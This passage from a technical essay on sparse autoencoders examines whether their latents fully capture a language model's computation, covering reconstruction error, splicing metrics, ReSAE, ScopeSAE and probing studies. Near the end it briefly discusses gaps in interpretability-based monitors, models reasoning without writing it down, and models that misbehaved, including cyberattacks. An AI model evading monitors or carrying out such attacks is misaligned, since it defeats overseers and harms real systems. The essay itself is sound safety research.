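Another result counts somewhat against unfamiliar states as the main cause. Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues expected that setting the errors to zero, instead of to their averages, would create a more unnatural state and worsen performance. When they tried it, restoring latents worked better than before, and with 100 latents at layers 16 to 19 it brought faithfulness to 1.0. Later layers could evidently choose the right verb without the errors, although so many restored latents supply much of the answer.

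The researchers describe their results as preliminary. They studied one grammatical task in one model, and ablations can understate a node's importance because other parts of the model sometimes compensate. To test the hypothesis more directly, they tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents are shared across several layers, but too many of its latents never activated for it to be useful. A working crosscoder might assign a single latent to all stages of a computation.

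They also withdrew an early finding from a separate experiment. Probes trained on the errors had seemed to detect some properties of a sentence better than probes trained on the full activations. The advantage disappeared with a better method of fitting the probes.

### Graphs without error nodes

One way to avoid error nodes is to build circuits from the model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) for the finding that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of latents. Its own task circuits for Gemma 2 2B were about ten times smaller when built from latents (226 on average, against 2,242 neurons), but the errors were held fixed, so the latents did not have to represent them. However, human raters recruited by Marks and colleagues found neurons significantly less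 interpretable than latents.

Even a graph with no error nodes can omit part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". An attribution graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it, because the graph treats the attention patterns as fixed.

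*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) divides up a model's weights instead of its activations. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into many simple pieces, plus a leftover term that makes the sum exact. The pieces are trained so that only a few are necessary for any given input, and attribution graphs are then drawn between them. The paper acknowledges that these graphs do not fully explain the network's computational graph. An attribution estimates how strongly one piece influences another, but not how several pieces combine in a nonlinear layer. The estimate can also be wrong. For example, if an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a gradient-based attribution tends to underestimate the effect of removing the input that caused this.

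Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles a search for latent-preserving perturbations. For each input, they let an optimizer weaken or remove only the pieces that their method had classified as unimportant. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after about 20 optimization steps and 40.2 after 320, so changing only these pieces could drastically alter the output.

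They don't conclude that the decomposition is wrong, because a strong enough optimizer can combine many small, normally harmless interactions between inactive pieces into a large effect. Demanding complete robustness might therefore mean rejecting good explanations, so they suggest requiring robustness only to the ablations someone would realistically perform when studying or editing the model. A comparable standard for a sparse dictionary would give more weight to errors copied between ordinary prompts than to vectors found by a long search.

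## Whether better reconstruction means better coverage of behavior

Circuit studies examine one behavior at a time. Researchers who compare whole dictionaries mostly rely on two averages over ordinary text: the variance explained and the rise in prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Sufficiency is a much stricter standard, because a single pair of states with equal codes but different outputs refutes it.

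### What an average can miss

Suppose activations have a total variance of 100 per token, and a dictionary omits a feature that adds a vector of length 3 on one token in 10,000. The squared error on each of those tokens rises by 3² = 9. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is 9/10,000 = 0.0009, which lowers variance explained by 0.0009 percentage points, for example from 90 percent to 89.9991 percent.

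The training objective gives the rare feature just as little weight. A latent for a feature of length 1 that occurs on one token in 100 would remove 0.01 from the average squared error, 11 times as much as a latent for the rare feature. A dictionary with a limited number of latents therefore reduces the error more by learning the weaker, more common feature, even if the model's choice between two answers depends on the rare one.

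Splicing measures the effect on the output, but the loss is still an average over tokens. Suppose omitting the rare feature raises the loss by 2 on the affected tokens, which cuts the probability of the correct next token to about a seventh. The average loss would rise by only 0.0002. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise 500 times as large, 0.10, for an ordinary TopK SAE on Llama 3.2 1B, so nobody would notice the extra 0.0002.

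If the dictionary omitted 1,000 such features and they occurred independently, 9.5 percent of tokens would contain at least one of them.

| Measure | One feature omitted | 1,000 features omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | falls by 0.0009 points | falls by 0.9 points |
| Loss after splicing | rises by 0.0002 | rises by 0.2 |
| Worst-case sufficiency | can fail | can fail |

Loss after splicing would probably expose the larger omission, while a fall of 0.9 points in variance explained could easily pass for a minor difference between training runs. Neither measure would expose a single missing feature. (Sufficiency "can" fail because other latents might still reveal whether the feature is present.)

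Two common ways of reporting the loss make changes in the output even harder to see. The first divides the rise in loss by the much larger rise from setting the activation to zero. Zeng and colleagues' figures imply a denominator of about 7, so a rise of 0.10 is reported as nearly 99 percent "recovered". The second reports only the net change. If splicing lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token and raises it by 0.3 on another, the average improves even though the output changed on both. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative, but it is usually averaged too.

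Worst-case sufficiency replaces the average with the largest difference in output between any two states with the same code. Random sampling can't establish it, because even 30,000 random pairs without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that failures occur in fewer than about one pair in 10,000. A search can find rarer failures, but if it can write any vector into the model, it will find some for almost any sparse dictionary. A useful worst-case score should therefore count only a limited set of states, such as those that real text produces.

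With less effort, researchers could look at the worst tokens in data they already have. Zeng and colleagues evaluate on 10 million tokens, where a feature that occurs once in 10,000 tokens would appear about 1,000 times. Listing the tokens with the highest KL divergence after splicing could reveal it. Checking the worst cases would also have helped with the agreement circuit in Gemma 2 2B, whose average faithfulness hid near-total failure on about half the prompts.

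### A larger error that does less damage

Even when averaged, variance explained and loss can rank dictionaries differently. *ReSAE*, which trains each later SAE only on what a linear prediction from an earlier layer misses, gives an example. Its experiment on Pythia-1.4B used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with 65,536 latents per layer and 40 to 320 of them active per token. Depending on the sparsity, the standard SAEs explained 82.3 to 90.2 percent of the variance in the original activations, and the ReSAE versions 78.0 to 86.4 percent.

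The ReSAE versions nevertheless gave a lower loss than the standard SAEs at every sparsity level when each SAE received activations from an unmodified run. With 320 active latents, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model. When each SAE instead received activations altered by earlier splices, the standard SAEs did better with very sparse codes, and the ReSAE versions did better with 160 or 320 active latents.

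On Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active latents, the ReSAEs had a larger advantage under altered activations. Splicing them in raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, depending on which layers were spliced, while the standard SAEs raised it by 1.59 to 2.37. Even the increases with ReSAEs are a serious drop in performance.

A larger reconstruction error can affect the output less if it lies mostly in directions to which the model is less sensitive. But the two kinds of dictionary also differ in how many latents they use. ReSAE rebuilds the activation at layer 18 from that layer's latents plus a prediction based on the reconstruction at layer 12, which itself depends on the latents at layers 12, 6 and 0. It can therefore use four times as many active latents as a standard SAE does at layer 18. This matters most in the test with unmodified inputs, where the splice at layer 18 overwrites the whole residual stream.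 The earlier splices cannot affect the output, so the test compares only the two reconstructions of layer 18. The additional latents may account for part of ReSAE's advantage.

With ReSAE, an interpreter also has to read the codes at all four layers together to determine the reconstruction at layer 18. Two states with equal codes at layer 18 can have different reconstructions there if their codes at the earlier layers differ.

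Other tests of the same dictionaries gave mixed results on which is better. At 40 active latents per token, classifiers using five latents were right 87.9 percent of the time with ReSAE and 84.9 percent with standard SAEs. But when the experimenters deleted latents to remove a misleading cue from a classifier, the standard SAEs usually did better.

### Reconstruction says little about how latents combine

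Someone who knows what each latent does by itself may still be wrong about what several do together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measure how often this happens. For each prompt, they take the 16 most active latents, remove random subsets of them from the activation, and record a score such as the logit difference between the right and wrong verb. They use 256 of these subsets to fit a model that adds up one effect per latent, then use the model to predict the score for 128 others.

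The additive model usually fits the score well. In 18 combinations of language model and task, it typically left 1.5 to 8.2 percent of the variation in the score unexplained. Adding a term for each pair of latents improved the ranking of the subsets in all 18 combinations.

Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 3 1B to see whether better reconstruction goes with better predictions. They counted how often the additive model got the direction of a change wrong. They also measured its selection regret, which is the gap between the score of the subset it ranks highest and the best subset's score, as a share of the full range of scores. The table shows rank correlations over 1,800 measurements per task. "Additive misfit" is the share of variation the additive model leaves unexplained.

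| Correlation between | Copying a name | Subject-verb agreement | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction and unexplained variance | −0.080 | −0.114 | −0.013 |
| Wrong direction and additive misfit | 0.269 | 0.430 | 0.396 |
| Regret and unexplained variance | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Regret and additive misfit | 0.220 | 0.235 | 0.199 |

Unexplained variance was barely correlated with either kind of mistake. Where there was a correlation, worse reconstruction went with slightly fewer wrong directions. Additive misfit had higher correlations, but these are weaker evidence than they seem because misfit is calculated from the same predictions as the mistakes. The pooled figures also mix differences between prompts with differences between SAEs. Six SAEs are too few to show whether choosing the one with the best reconstruction would help.

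In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 latents' contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total and spanned the same directions, so the reconstruction and its error were exactly the same. The additive model still fitted the original latents better in all 18 combinations. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it left 2.2 percent of the variation unexplained with the latents and 12.0 percent with the mixtures. No measure of reconstruction could have detected this difference, which is good evidence that SAEs find meaningful units.

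None of these experiments tests whether the latents are sufficient to determine the output, because they all leave the reconstruction error in place and so don't show what it contributes. Sufficiency also doesn't require the latents' effects to add up, since the output could depend on them through a very complicated function. But an account of behavior that lists latents and their separate effects does require this. When Ma and colleagues combined 16 published steering directions in Llama 3.1 8B, an additive model left 64 percent of the variation in exam accuracy unexplained, and adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this only to 39 percent.

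### When dropping the error helps

ScopeSAE provides the best evidence that a reconstruction error can be mostly unhelpful to the model. For each token, the method computes the gradient g of the next token's log probability with respect to the activation x at each of layers 3 to 11 of Llama 3.2 1B. It then picks the layer with the largest g · x, which roughly measures how much the prediction depends on that activation. Zeng and colleagues trained one TopK SAE with 16,384 latents on the selected activations. When they spliced the SAE into the model, they replaced each token's activation with its reconstruction only at the layer selected for that token.

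The table compares it with a TopK SAE at layer 11 and with RouteSAE, which learns to choose a layer it can reconstruct well. All three have 64 active latents per token.

| Dictionary | Squared error, relative to the activation | Change in loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | −0.20 | 495 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | +0.11 | 83 |
| TopK | 0.13 | +0.10 | 109 |

ScopeSAE had the worst reconstruction of the three, but the spliced model predicted text better than the original model. The method uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could explain the improvement. Zeng and colleagues repeated the test using the model's own most likely token instead, and the loss still fell by 0.21.

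They explain the result by comparing the error with the gradient. The absolute cosine similarity between the error and the gradient averaged 0.0103, below the 0.0176 expected for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. It averaged 0.0420 for the reconstruction and 0.0329 for the original activation. They then split the error into parts parallel and orthogonal to the gradient and added each back to the reconstruction. Adding the parallel part lowered the loss by 0.111, so it contained a little useful information, while adding the orthogonal part raised the loss by 0.330.

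If these results are typical of ScopeSAE's errors, most of what its latents leave out does not help the model predict the next token. That counts against the claim that a large error always means the latents miss useful computation.

The omitted part may still affect the output. Adding back the orthogonal part changed the loss three times as much as adding back the parallel part. The gradient gives only the slope at the original activation, and a large change to the activation can change the loss even in a direction where that slope is zero. The KL divergence also suggests an effect. It is probably a sum over passages of 512 tokens, which would make it about 1.0 per token for ScopeSAE and 0.2 for the TopK SAE. The model with ScopeSAE spliced in therefore predicts text better but matches the original model less closely, and an account of behavior has to describe what the original model does,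 including its mistakes.

A few exceptional tokens would also barely change the average. Suppose that on one token in 10,000 the error has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the gradient, because it contains a feature that decides the answer. The average would rise from 0.0103 to 0.0104. Zeng and colleagues report that the effects of adding back each part had the same sign in over 99 percent of evaluation batches, but the result for each batch is also an average over many tokens.

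The gradient, as Zeng and colleagues define it, also covers only the next token. A name early in a sentence may have little influence on the following word and still determine the answer ten words later. Such information could lie in the error, orthogonal to the gradient, and reach the later answer through attention. Zeng and colleagues also tested the gradients for other likely next tokens and found similar results, but those gradients too concern only the next prediction.

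A latent-preserving perturbation can also differ from the errors that occur on ordinary text. By the earlier count, 64 active latents in 2,048 dimensions leave at least 1,984 dimensions free. The worst case depends on how much of the gradient lies in those dimensions, and the gradient's alignment with the average error does not determine that amount.

ScopeSAE's code is less complete than the splicing result suggests, for two reasons. First, ScopeSAE rescales every activation to a standard mean and spread before encoding, then restores the original mean and spread after decoding. An activation and a copy twice as long therefore get the same code, although later layers may process them differently. Second, it splices different tokens at different layers. If a token is spliced at layer 11, other tokens can read its unaltered activation through attention at every earlier layer, so some information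 reaches the output without passing through the latents.

A further experiment suggests that the code contains information that the reconstruction loses. Zeng and colleagues froze the encoder and retrained only the decoder, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model's output. The divergence fell from 495 to 98, so most of it had come from the decoder and not from information missing in the code. The loss had been lower than the original model's but was now 0.07 higher. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that the improvement depended on decoder directions aligned with the prediction. But a penalty that pulls the output toward the original model's would shrink any advantage over that model, whatever its cause.

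### How much completeness different uses need

Whether these gaps matter depends on how someone uses the dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones, and argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovery. For example, a researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. An SAE supplies a long list of candidates, such as "mentions a protest", and the researcher picks the ones that predict clicks.

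An unreliable latent does limited harm here because the researcher can check the idea without it. Once the idea is described in words, people or a language model can label the headlines directly. Detection and steering use the latent's values, so its errors become errors in the result.

This check catches false leads but not omissions. If no latent responds to a concept, the concept never appears on the list and nobody tests it. That is a minor problem for a researcher who wants some good hypotheses. It matters more in a safety audit, another use that Peng and colleagues propose, if the auditor treats the absence of a worrying latent as evidence that the model is safe. They also acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts, and they cite some recent successes of SAEs on such problems.

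Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied detection by comparing probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained on the full activations. They used 113 binary classification datasets, with Gemma 2 9B as the main model. Because they expected latents to help most under difficult conditions, they also tested small training sets, imbalanced classes, incorrect labels and test data unlike the training data.

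One study tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's available methods improved the final test score. To avoid choosing winners after the fact, it assumed the practitioner would pick the method that did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes gave no consistent improvement. In a direct comparison under normal conditions, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of datasets. This rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes combined latents from every token in the text, but fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also use every token. Performance rose slightly across eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

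A latent's label can overstate what the latent covers. One latent, labeled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where 0.50 is chance. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. A monitor built on this latent would miss the same content in another language. Other latents may have covered the French phrase, so the dictionary as a whole does not necessarily have this gap.

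Probing results are only indirect evidence about completeness. Even if a dictionary contained everything the model uses, probes on its latents might do no better than probes on the raw activations. The SAE probes also used at most 128 latents, so the omitted latents may account for some of their disadvantage. Probes did better on SAEs with more active latents, but dictionary width made little difference. This fits the geometry described earlier, in which most of the directions a code can miss result from sparsity rather than the number of available latents.

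Someone who only wants to detect a known concept can deal with an incomplete dictionary most simply by reading the activations as well. This doesn't help someone who wants a full account of how the model reaches its answers. A full account has to explain how the latents interact, and it also needs the latents to be sufficient, or at least a credible limit on how much the remainder can change the output.

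Two of the main groups that pursued such accounts have since changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems it could work on directly, with empirical feedback on its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. The team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

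Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but also gives reasons for the change of priorities that have little to do with dictionaries. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so they are harder to monitor from their text alone. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models have misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real systems. Both would be reasons to use quicker methods even if sparse dictionaries were nearly complete, so the change is weak evidence about how much the dictionaries miss.

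Lindsey reports more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Researchers could test these translations the same way as a sparse code, by looking for two internal states that receive the same description but produce different behavior.
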